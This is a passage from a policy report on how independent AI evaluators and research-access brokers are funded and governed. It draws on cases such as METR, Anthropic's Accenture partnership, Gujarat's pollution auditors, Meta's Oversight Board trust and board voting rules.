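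The dollar value can still be misleading. If a developer halves its prices, the same number of queries is worth half as much in the accounts, although the broker depends on them as much as before. Unused credits inflate the total, and access to an unreleased model has no list price. A broker should therefore publish the number of tokens each developer offered and the number researchers used, next to the dollar value, and list unpriced access separately. It should also publish the largest funder's share, which is at least a third for the example broker, and each contribution's end date.

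Credits tempt a broker less than a grant for staff would, because they pass straight to researchers and pay nobody's salary. But a broker with few credits supports few projects, and its other funders will notice.

### Who funds outside evaluations

Funding patterns among evaluators give some idea of how many independent sources a broker could turn to. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and how it was tested. It traced each evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation responsible and then to that organisation's funders.

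Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% (about 353) were internal to the developers. A small group of evaluators did the remaining third-party work, with the same ones appearing across developers. In some cases, a developer funded an evaluator that helped to assess its models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supported the evaluators.

When there are few evaluators and few funders, funding can look concentrated by chance. The researchers found significantly more concentration than random allocation would produce, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This doesn't show that any funder influenced a result, because the few foundations that care about frontier AI would naturally support the same few specialists.

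The map is also limited to what evaluators and funders disclose, and it omits outside work that developers chose not to cite in their system cards. Even so, a broker that replaces developers' money with grants may have to seek them from the same few foundations that already fund many of its applicants.

### Accenture, paid by Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is the clearest recent case of a developer paying its own evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will have the leading role. It will evaluate models, test their safeguards and red-team them (deliberately try to make them misbehave).

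Anthropic was open about the conflict of interest. It said that it would fund the work directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June.

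Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for AI model evaluation. The announcement does not describe Anthropic's $1bn as a fee to Accenture. Accenture's investment may affect its independence just as much, because it is building a service whose customers would be developers. Both companies also plan to work with other partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. An evaluator that hopes to win contracts from other developers has a reason to become known as easy to work with.

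Accenture also had a large business relationship with Anthropic before the evaluation began. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Accenture sells Claude-based services to other companies, including a cybersecurity platform launched with Anthropic. It is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture, its parent company, would have to explain the finding to its own clients.

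Accenture has many other clients and could afford to lose this contract. It also knows how businesses use AI, which a small research group may not. But Arthur Andersen was a large accounting firm too, and it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Faculty has done anything similar. The comparison shows only that a client's other business can be worth more to an auditor than the audit.

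### METR, which takes tokens but no fees

METR is funded mostly by donations. It lists among its supporters the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and none comes from AI companies. But AI companies give METR free tokens, which it also uses for everyday research and engineering, so losing one company's tokens would affect more than METR's tests of that company's models. Anthropic also gives METR's embedded staff hardware and office space.

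METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR would accept donations from individual employees of AI labs if they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. She listed these donations and free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The example broker gets a third of its cash from developers, so it would meet a limit of one half if only cash counted, but exceed it if model credits counted too.

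Refusing developers' money can make it harder for a broker to hire. Barnes wrote that rapidly rising pay at AI companies made recruitment harder for METR, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers after its recent fundraising. A broker that wants staff who understand frontier models will face the same competition, and developers can make it more expensive for the broker to stay independent by paying their own engineers more.

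### The donors' own investments

Money that reaches an evaluator through a foundation may have come from an AI company. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among those who questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had invested in Anthropic. In September, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's shares help fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which support METR.

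Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it, but added some figures. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, and estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of the company. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965bn in May. If the stake is 0.8%, a 1% fall in the company's value would reduce the stake's value by about $77m, more than the $71m METR raised in six months. A funder with such a stake could therefore lose more from bad news about Anthropic than it spends on evaluators.

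To show that this affected METR's work, critics would have to establish that the shares belong to one of METR's funders, that the funder put their price above its charitable purpose, and that METR adjusted its findings to suit the funder. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that they did not literally go to his organisation. METR doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its donors, but its list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, whose names don't reveal whose money they hold.

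Critics also point to personal ties. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR staff would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, which generally treat having lived with or dated the people being audited as a conflict of interest. He also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

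*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that includes METR. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how readers would react if the companies were oil producers. He says the map is not exhaustive, and he used AI extensively to draw it, so anyone relying on a particular link should check it.

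METR has responded that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. This addresses direct payment but not donors' shareholdings or friendships. METR handles those through a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it discloses conflicts it cannot remove. The policy's test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details, and Bak-Coleman thinks METR's funding fails it.

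The connections are evidence that findings could be biased, not that any were altered. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe could encourage an evaluator to exaggerate danger as easily as to flatter Anthropic. A broker with such donors might also favour research on catastrophic risks over research on discrimination or privacy, even if no developer asked it to. Brokers can reduce these risks by asking large donors to declare their holdings in developers and by seeking some money from outside the field.

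Philanthropic money is also easily mixed with other income. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google. It created its FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI. Even a foundation with no AI investments can decline to renew a grant. An irrevocable trust protects money already given, but the donor can still withhold the next gift.

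### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which might gain from rules that exclude a consulting company, though everyone signed in a personal capacity.

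The signatories set five conditions. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and open about their methods, access and findings. They should be protected against retaliation and have access equivalent to that of a developer's highly privileged employees. Developers should use several evaluators with different expertise.

Most of the financial requirements fall under independence. At a minimum, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment or rewards that depend on its findings. It should also keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. Under the condition on retaliation, evaluators also need funding they can expect to keep after reaching unflattering conclusions.

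| Condition | Faculty, paid by Anthropic | METR, with free tokens but no fees | An evaluator with only foundation money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer owns or governs it | Appears to pass; it belongs to Accenture | Passes | Passes, but donors may own shares in developers |
| No other significant business with developers | Fails, because of Accenture's trade with Anthropic | Passes if free tokens don't count as business | Passes |
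| No reward that depends on findings | No sign of such a fee | Takes no fee, but developers could stop the tokens | Depends on the terms of the grants |
| Funding survives unflattering findings | Not shown, since Anthropic pays directly | True of the donations but not of the tokens | Safe from developers, but not from the foundations |

These verdicts are based on the published terms, and a private contract could change some of them. The letter does not rule out payment by a developer. Faculty fails the second condition because of the rest of Accenture's business, and would fail it even if a government paid for the evaluation.

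Anthropic uses a narrower test. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A company of Accenture's size could sell a lot to Anthropic and buy a lot from it without depending on it, but the Forum's rule would still exclude that company. For a broker, the Forum's rule is safer, because outsiders can more easily see whether two companies trade than judge whether one depends on the other.

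Neither test clearly covers credits. If its largest supplier withdrew after an unwelcome project, the example broker would not go bankrupt, but it would lose a third of its resources. That is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on retaliation.

### What happened in Gujarat when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

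Gujarat already had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Even so, plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

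The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which the researchers assigned at random to a new system. They changed four things for these plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
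- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors also reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation is the typical spread of readings). The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

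Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firms reported more honestly when the plant no longer chose and paid them. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as one package and could not isolate the effect of each. They argue that the parts support one another. Without repeat checks, for instance, auditors could take the higher pay without doing better audits, and repeat checks are less effective if a reputation for leniency still wins business. A developer or broker that copied only the central pool could not expect the same results. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

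The Gujarat approach may not work as well for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but evaluators of frontier models often disagree about how hard to push a model and what its behaviour means. Repeat checks would therefore work best for tests with fixed questions and scoring, run on a saved version of the model. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks. Random assignment would achieve little if only two organisations could do the work.

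Enforcement matters too. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant, and Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. Without a regulator that has similar powers, better evaluations might inform the public more accurately without changing what developers do.

The warning about clients who choose and pay their own auditors is the part most likely to carry over to AI. Illinois' SB 315, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". On that wording, the developer hires its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. AI evaluators may be far more honest than auditors who sold reports for less than the cost of measuring anything, but they have the same incentive to please the client.

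A broker can copy more of the experiment than a developer can, because it controls its own review process. The example broker could assign reviewers to its 200 applications at random, after removing anyone with a conflict, and pay them a flat fee. A second panel could then rescore a random 40 applications, the same 20%, without seeing the first decision. If the first reviewers consistently marked down projects that might embarrass a developer, the difference between the two panels' scores would eventually show it. Forty applications a year is a small sample, though, and the comparison would miss any bias that both panels shared.

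Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund for AI assessments. Each large developer would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10m to $50m per company by their estimate from 2025 figures. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers, start it. That would bring in money quickly, but the Forum would also write the first rules on who qualifies as an assessor.

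A common fund doesn't solve the problem of credits, since each developer's credits work only on its own models. Developers could instead pay the cash value of their credits into the fund, and the broker could buy queries at list price. Developers would still supply two-thirds of the example broker's resources, but if a fixed formula set their payments for several years, no single company could cut its share because it disliked a project. The broker would still need each developer's agreement to sell it the queries.

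## How Meta's Oversight Board trust shields money from its funder

A common fund makes it harder for one company to punish a broker by cutting its contribution. In 2019 Meta instead paid several years of funding in advance into a trust and gave up the right to take it back. The trust pays for the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up.

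The Oversight Board rules on what users may post and deals with a single company, so it is not an access broker. But it depends on money from a company that its decisions can embarrass, and Meta went further than most funders to address that problem. According to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), people had often told the company to ensure the Board's independence from it, and the trust was one response.

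### How the money reaches the Board

In a trust, a settlor hands property to trustees, who must use it as the trust's deed directs. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse the property. Meta used a purpose trust, which Delaware allows and which serves a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. Business Law Today (2019) called this a "rather creative" use of Delaware law.

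The Oversight Board (2026) publishes the trust deed, which the trustees last amended in December 2025 with Meta's consent. The deed sets up a chain between Meta's money and the Board.

| Part | Role | Who appoints | Who removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate trustee, a bank or trust company | Holds and invests the money, keeps the accounts | Meta | More than 66% of the individual trustees, with Meta's consent |
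| Individual trustees, three to six people | Decide on spending, protect the Board's independence | Meta | A majority of the other trustees, or Meta at certain times |
| Operating company | Runs the Board from day to day | The trust owns it, and the individual trustees manage it | Managers lose the role when they stop being trustees |
| Board members | Decide cases | The trust | The operating company's managers, with the individual trustees' consent |

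The managers can order the bank to pay the operating company's costs without asking Meta. This is the trust's main achievement, because Meta cannot delay the Board's salaries over a ruling it dislikes.

The safeguard in the last row of the table is weaker than it seems. The managers need the individual trustees' consent to dismiss a Board member, but the same people hold both roles.

It is also unclear who would hold the trustees to the trust's purpose, since there are no beneficiaries to sue them. Delaware's statute provides for an enforcer, but the deed mentions one only in a clause that limits the bank's liability. A broker that copied this model should name an enforcer.

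### What "irrevocable" does and does not bar

Meta cannot cancel the trust or reclaim what it has paid in, so it would get no refund by letting the Board fail. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, they and Meta together choose organisations that protect free expression to receive any remaining money.

One clause lets Meta take assets out of the trust if it puts in others of equal value. It is meant to make Meta the owner of the assets for income tax purposes. The individual trustees must be satisfied that the values match, so a swap changes what the trust holds without reducing its value.

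The trust protects only money that has already been paid into it. Apart from some insurance premiums, the Oversight Board's trust deed does not require anyone to contribute more. The trustees can recommend a further contribution, but Meta may refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion".

Meta also kept considerable influence over the trustees. It fills vacancies and names the chair. An individual trustee's first term lasts two years, and each later term lasts three. Meta can tell any trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of a term. It can also do so at the start of a renewed term, and the latest amendment appears to have lengthened that window from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can do this during 18 of the 36 months of a renewed term.

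Meta can also dismiss an individual trustee if anyone has filed a formal police complaint, in any country, accusing the trustee of gross negligence or certain other misconduct. The deed does not require a charge or a conviction.

Each individual trustee receives $200,000 a year and the chair $220,000, adjusted for inflation since 2019, so six trustees cost at least $1.22m a year. Good trustees may well deserve the money, but they depend on Meta for reappointment, and Meta is the company they are supposed to keep at a distance.

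Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020) let the company remove the chair from that role only if the chair had broken its rules and the bank agreed. The current deed lists no grounds for removal, but a majority of the other individual trustees, who know the chair's work, must agree.

Meta also has veto powers. The trustees need its consent to amend the deed, form a new company, move money to another trust or change the charter, which defines the Board's authority. Meta cannot make these changes alone, and a change to the charter also needs a majority of the Board's members.

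Finally, the bank must send monthly accounts to Meta by the third day of the following month. The stated reason is that Meta, as a listed company, has to report its finances. The accounts also keep Meta informed of how many months of money the Board has left.

### How long the money lasts

Meta has announced four sums. The Oversight Board reports the first two, and CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports the other two.

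| Year | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130m | First contribution |
| 2022 | $150m | Second contribution |
| 2024 | At least $90m | At least $30m a year for three years |
| May 2026 | $13m | To keep the Board running through 2028 |

The amounts in the table add up to $383m, but Meta may not have paid in that much. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites an Engadget report that the Board had received over $280m, which is roughly the first two contributions alone. Engadget may have left out later payments, Meta may have paid little of the 2024 pledge by then, or part of the pledge may have been a release of money already in the trust.

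At the promised $30m a year, the first $130m would last four years and four months, the $150m five years, and the $13m a little over five months. These are rough estimates, because the $30m is promised funding and actual spending may differ. If the Board spent the whole $383m between 2020 and 2028, it would average about $43m a year, so $30m probably means a smaller Board than before. The trust's audited accounts would show the actual spending. The bank must prepare them every year and may publish them once Meta has accepted them.

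Meta regained leverage over the Board more than two and a half years before the Board's funding was due to run out at the end of 2028. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and the two sides were negotiating a compromise.

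Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) added, from the same report, that ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option, but that the sources did not know what the Board would have to change to get more. A body in that position has a reason to guess what its funder wants.

An organisation has to plan well beyond its next payment. A trustee who began a three-year term in 2026 would serve into 2029, after the funding was due to end. If redundancy pay and unfinished cases took half a year's spending when the organisation closed, the trustees would need to hold back $15m, more than the whole top-up of May 2026.

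That top-up also shows why a pledge is weaker than a payment. According to Tolomia, Meta had transferred only half of a reduced sum for 2028 while talks about the Board's future continued. If that sum is the $13m, then $6.5m was still in Meta's accounts, where the trust could not protect it.

### What Meta controls without touching the money

Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. It does not have to follow the Board's policy recommendations, but it has agreed to respond to them publicly. The Board can write a broader policy opinion only when Meta asks for one, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*.

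These limits mattered in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The changes surprised the Board. It delayed four open hate speech cases so that it could question Meta about the new rules. It had no similar way to question Meta about fact-checking, because users' appeals rarely raise the subject. Paolo Carozza, a law professor who sits on the Board, told Engadget that the problem was hard to address through the Board's ordinary cases.

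The Board also relies on Meta for information. It can ask the company questions about a case, but it can't search Meta's systems to check the answers. Meta also refers policy questions and some of the cases to the Board, and Platformer's sources said these referrals had slowed. Fewer referrals would make the Board less relevant even if its budget stayed the same.

The Board's figures on recommendations look better. It made over 300 between 2020 and 2025, and Meta carried out about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a high rate for advice Meta was free to ignore. But the percentage counts a clearer help page the same as a change to a major rule, and a Board that wanted a good record could learn to recommend things Meta would accept. The percentage also leaves out decisions on which nobody asked the Board's opinion, such as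 the end of fact-checking.

Meta's vetoes have stopped the Board from finding other clients, the most obvious way for it to become less dependent on Meta. The trust's purpose covers content on "one or more online platforms", and the deed allows other American companies to pay in. But GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relayed in April 2026 that the Board had taken steps towards working with other companies and that Meta had so far declined to go ahead. Working for AI companies would require changes to the Board's legal documents.

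Although no other company had publicly shown interest in working with it, the Board tested ten AI models in July without Meta's involvement, according to Bell (2026) in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. In October it published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board would like these developers' business, so readers should treat its advice on oversight as partly a sales pitch.

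### Whether the Board has gone quiet

The Board kept criticizing Meta publicly as its funding became uncertain, whereas a captured board would probably have softened its criticism. In April 2025 it rebuked Meta for "hastily" dismantling fact-checking. In March 2026, shortly before the reports of funding cuts, it warned that Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that replaced fact-checkers, was not a proper substitute.

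The criticism continued after the May top-up. In September the Board called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). In October the Board's co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of an Instagram account linked to "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump, and of content about Brazil's election (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

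The Board may still have held back some criticisms, since outsiders cannot see those it decided not to make. The timing of the cuts does not prove that Meta reduced funding as a punishment. Platformer linked the cuts to a wider shift from human to automated moderation and to the cost of building AI infrastructure.

Supporters of the model can point to more than 200 rulings that Meta had to follow, and to years of public criticism that the company paid for and could not stop. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza credits Meta with accepting a level of independent scrutiny that other companies have not. He speaks for the Board and was thanking its funder, but the claim is fair. Engadget reported that after the January 2025 changes, critics asked what the point of the Board was if Meta was making such important decisions on its own. Social Media Today's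 *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* notes that the Board was also meant to demonstrate a system for all social media platforms, which no longer seems to be a goal.

Both sides are largely right. The trust has helped keep the Board free to criticise Meta, but could not give the Board power over decisions Meta never submitted to it.

### A trust for the example broker

The example broker receives $2m a year in cash from developers. The developers could pay five years of this, $10m, into an irrevocable trust and let the trustees release $2m each year. If they made no further payments, the protection would shrink over time, as Meta's did. After three years the trust would hold $4m, enough for two more years.

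Annual top-ups would work better. If the developers added $2m every year, the trust would never hold less than $8m. A developer could still stop paying, but the broker would have four years to replace the money. After the initial $10m, the developers would give the same amount each year as before.

The broker's trust deed should also leave out most of the rights Meta kept. A university or a court could appoint the trustees, and developers should have no veto over new funders or clients. Anyone should be able to read the accounts as soon as the developers can.

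This would secure $2m of the broker's $12m. The other $6m from developers consists of model credits, which a trust cannot protect in the same way. Cash can stay in the trust's bank account even if the developer stops approving of the broker. A credit is a promise to answer queries later on the developer's own servers, so if the developer breaks that promise, the trustees cannot run the model themselves.

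Developers could instead put the cash value of the credits into the trust, as they could with a common fund. But five years of credits would cost them $30m, more than they spend on answering the queries, and the broker would still need them to sell it access.

A prepaid supply contract is more realistic, but it would need to prevent a developer from reducing access without openly withdrawing.

| The contract should promise | Otherwise the developer could |
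|---|---|
| A fixed number of tokens each year | Raise its prices, so that credits worth the same in dollars buy fewer queries |
| Every model on general sale, from the day of release | Keep researchers on an old model |
| Credits that last as long as the contract | Let them expire while the broker is still reviewing applications |
| The same model versions and query limits as paying customers get | Slow researchers' accounts until the work becomes impractical |
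| An exemption from the usage policy for approved projects | Suspend accounts for running tests that the broker approved |
| Continued access to a model until approved projects end, up to a fixed date | Retire the model halfway through a study |
| Objections to researchers only on listed security grounds | Turn away its critics one at a time |
| The same duties for any company that buys the developer | Lose the obligation in a takeover |

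The contract also needs a remedy that does not depend on a long lawsuit. The developer that supplies $4m of the credits could deposit $4m in cash with the trustees, who would return it at the end of the contract if the developer had kept its promises and give it to the broker if not. The deposit should be a fair estimate of the loss, since courts in many countries will not enforce a penalty far above it. The broker would use the money to buy a year of queries if the model were still on sale to the public, or to fund research on other models if it were not.

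White-box access and unreleased models are harder to guarantee than funding, because a cash deposit cannot replace them. A developer could come closest to an irrevocable gift by depositing a copy of the weights with a third party that ran the model for researchers, since it could not then withdraw the copy. But the copy would give thieves a second target, and few developers would agree to this for a model they were still selling. They might agree for retired models, which are worth less to them, though findings about an old model may not hold for the ones in use.

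## Check who sits on the board and what each seat can block

A supply contract protects the example broker only if the broker's board is willing to enforce it. Suppose the developer that provides $4m in credits breaks its promises and the broker can claim the $4m deposit. Developers nominate four of the nine board members who would vote on the claim, and under some voting rules those four could block it. The rules are in the charter or bylaws, and annual reports rarely mention them.

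### Six powers to look for in the charter

| Power | What to check | What a blocking minority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing board members | Who nominates, who confirms, and the grounds for dismissal | Leave a critic's seat empty |
| Choosing the broker's director | Votes needed to hire, renew and dismiss | Refuse any candidate known for being tough on developers |
| Budget | Votes needed, and what happens if the board can't agree | Hold up spending until the broker drops a project |
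| Research priorities | Whether the board writes the list or only approves it | Keep a subject off the list |
| Sanctions on a member | Who can bring a case and who votes on it | Protect a developer that broke its contract |
| Amending the rules | Votes needed, and whose consent the board must have | Preserve a bad charter |

The strength of a veto depends on what happens when the board makes no decision. Blocking a new budget achieves little if last year's continues automatically, but if spending stops, four people can close the broker by blocking the budget.

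Some of these powers may lie outside the board. The bylaws of the Internet Society Foundation (2017) make its parent, the Internet Society, the sole member, with the right to approve the annual budget and fundamental transactions. This is normal for a charity and its parent, but if a developers' association were the sole member of a broker, the number of developers on the board would hardly matter.

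### Why four votes out of nine can be enough

A two-thirds decision on a nine-member board needs six votes. If the four developer nominees vote against it together, the five outside members are one vote short. Three nominees could not block it, because the other six members could pass it. In general, if a board has *n* members and a decision needs *t* votes, the smallest group that can block it has *n* − *t* + 1 members, which here is 9 − 6 + 1 = 4.

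The two-thirds rule also restricts the nominees, who would need two outside members on their side to weaken the charter instead of the one they would need under a simple majority. It therefore makes sense to require two-thirds for changes to the clauses that protect the broker's independence, and a simple majority for sanctions.

Rival developers' interests are most likely to coincide on sanctions, because any penalty the board imposes on one developer sets a precedent for the others. Their nominees still won't always vote together. One might welcome a penalty against a competitor, and board members of a non-profit generally owe their duty to the organisation, whoever nominated them.

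A quorum, the number of members who must attend for a meeting to be valid, can give the minority a second veto. If the quorum is six, the four nominees can prevent any decision by staying away. If it is five, the outside members can meet without the nominees only if all five attend.

Outside members' absences also matter when the nominees attend. Suppose each outside member attends 90% of meetings, independently of the others, and the nominees attend all of them.

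| Outside members present | Share of meetings | Ordinary vote, if the two groups disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 59% | Outside members win 5–4 |
| Four | 33% | Tie at 4–4 |
| Three or fewer | 8% | Nominees win |

So in two meetings out of five, the outside members could not win an ordinary vote on their own. If the chair has a casting vote, whoever chairs the board breaks ties. Remote attendance and proxy votes would help, as would a rule that contested decisions need five votes however many people attend.

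### Recusal, vacancies and observers

Board members with a conflict of interest are usually expected to recuse themselves from the decision. Whether this helps depends on who steps aside and how the charter counts votes. The table below assumes that the board is voting on whether to sanction a developer that nominated one board member, and that the sanction needs a two-thirds majority.

| Who steps aside | Members voting | Votes needed | Result if all five outside members agree |
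|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 6 | Blocked |
| The developer's own nominee | 8 | 6 | Blocked by the other three nominees |
| All four nominees, two-thirds of those voting | 5 | 4 | Passes |
| All four nominees, two-thirds of all seats | 5 | 6 | Can never pass |

Under the last rule, even an ethical recusal works as a veto. The same happens if the quorum is six and recused members don't count as present. A charter should base both the approval threshold and the quorum on the members entitled to vote.

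Nomination rights can also erode the outside majority. When an outside member leaves, four outside members and four developer nominees remain. If the whole board chooses the replacement by simple majority, the nominees can block any candidate. Once all five outside seats have been refilled this way, every outside member would be someone at least one developer nominee had accepted. The remaining outside members could choose the replacement instead, though they might pick their friends. A university or scientific academy could also choose.

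A developer's observer attends without voting but can still learn which projects are under discussion, who supports them and when the results are due. Other people may also speak less freely in front of a company that supplies their credits. The chair should be able to send observers out for particular items and withhold the related papers.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its missing advisory board

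Companies hold every seat on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. Representatives of its member firms oversee its executive director, Chris Meserole, and the firms' fees fund it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. It is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and similar bodies. The Forum is open about being industry-supported, so it would be odd to accuse it of capture for serving its members. Its governance becomes a problem when it takes on work that calls for neutrality.

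In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* to set up an advisory board within months to help guide its strategy and priorities. In September 2024, a Forum web page still described the board in the future tense, with leaders from academia and civil society as members. By September 2026, the same page no longer mentioned it. The Forum may take outside advice in other ways, but no outsider has a published right to see its plans or receive an answer to an objection.

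### How the AI Safety Fund changed hands

The same October 2023 announcement launched the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research on frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI committed over $10m together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy, was to run the fund with help from a committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers.

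The funders had less control under this arrangement than a company board would have had, but the scope of the research was still narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* reports that the fund made its first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached itself, and that it would support only work on models developers had already deployed. That rule excluded the unreleased models that Apollo Research later argued evaluators most needed to see. The published documents don't show whether Meridian, the committee or the companies wanted the rule.

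The second round was open to applicants. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity proposals, offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project and listed criteria such as impact, feasibility and the team's record. It said the fund was independent of its funders and promised that critical views of them would not rule out a grant. A broker should make the same promise, but only its record of accepted and rejected proposals can show whether it keeps that promise.

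The Meridian Institute (2025) announced in May that it was closing, and blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for American non-profits. The Forum then took over the fund. Nothing suggests that the developers planned this, but it removed the intermediary between them and the grants.

| | Under Meridian | Under the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the fund | A non-profit with many other clients | An association whose board consists of developers |
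| Outside advice | Committee of outside and company experts and grantmakers | No committee mentioned |
| Topics | Model evaluations first, then open calls on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity | "Narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks |
| Grantees | Invited at first, then open competition | 11 announced in December 2025, from calls opened under Meridian |

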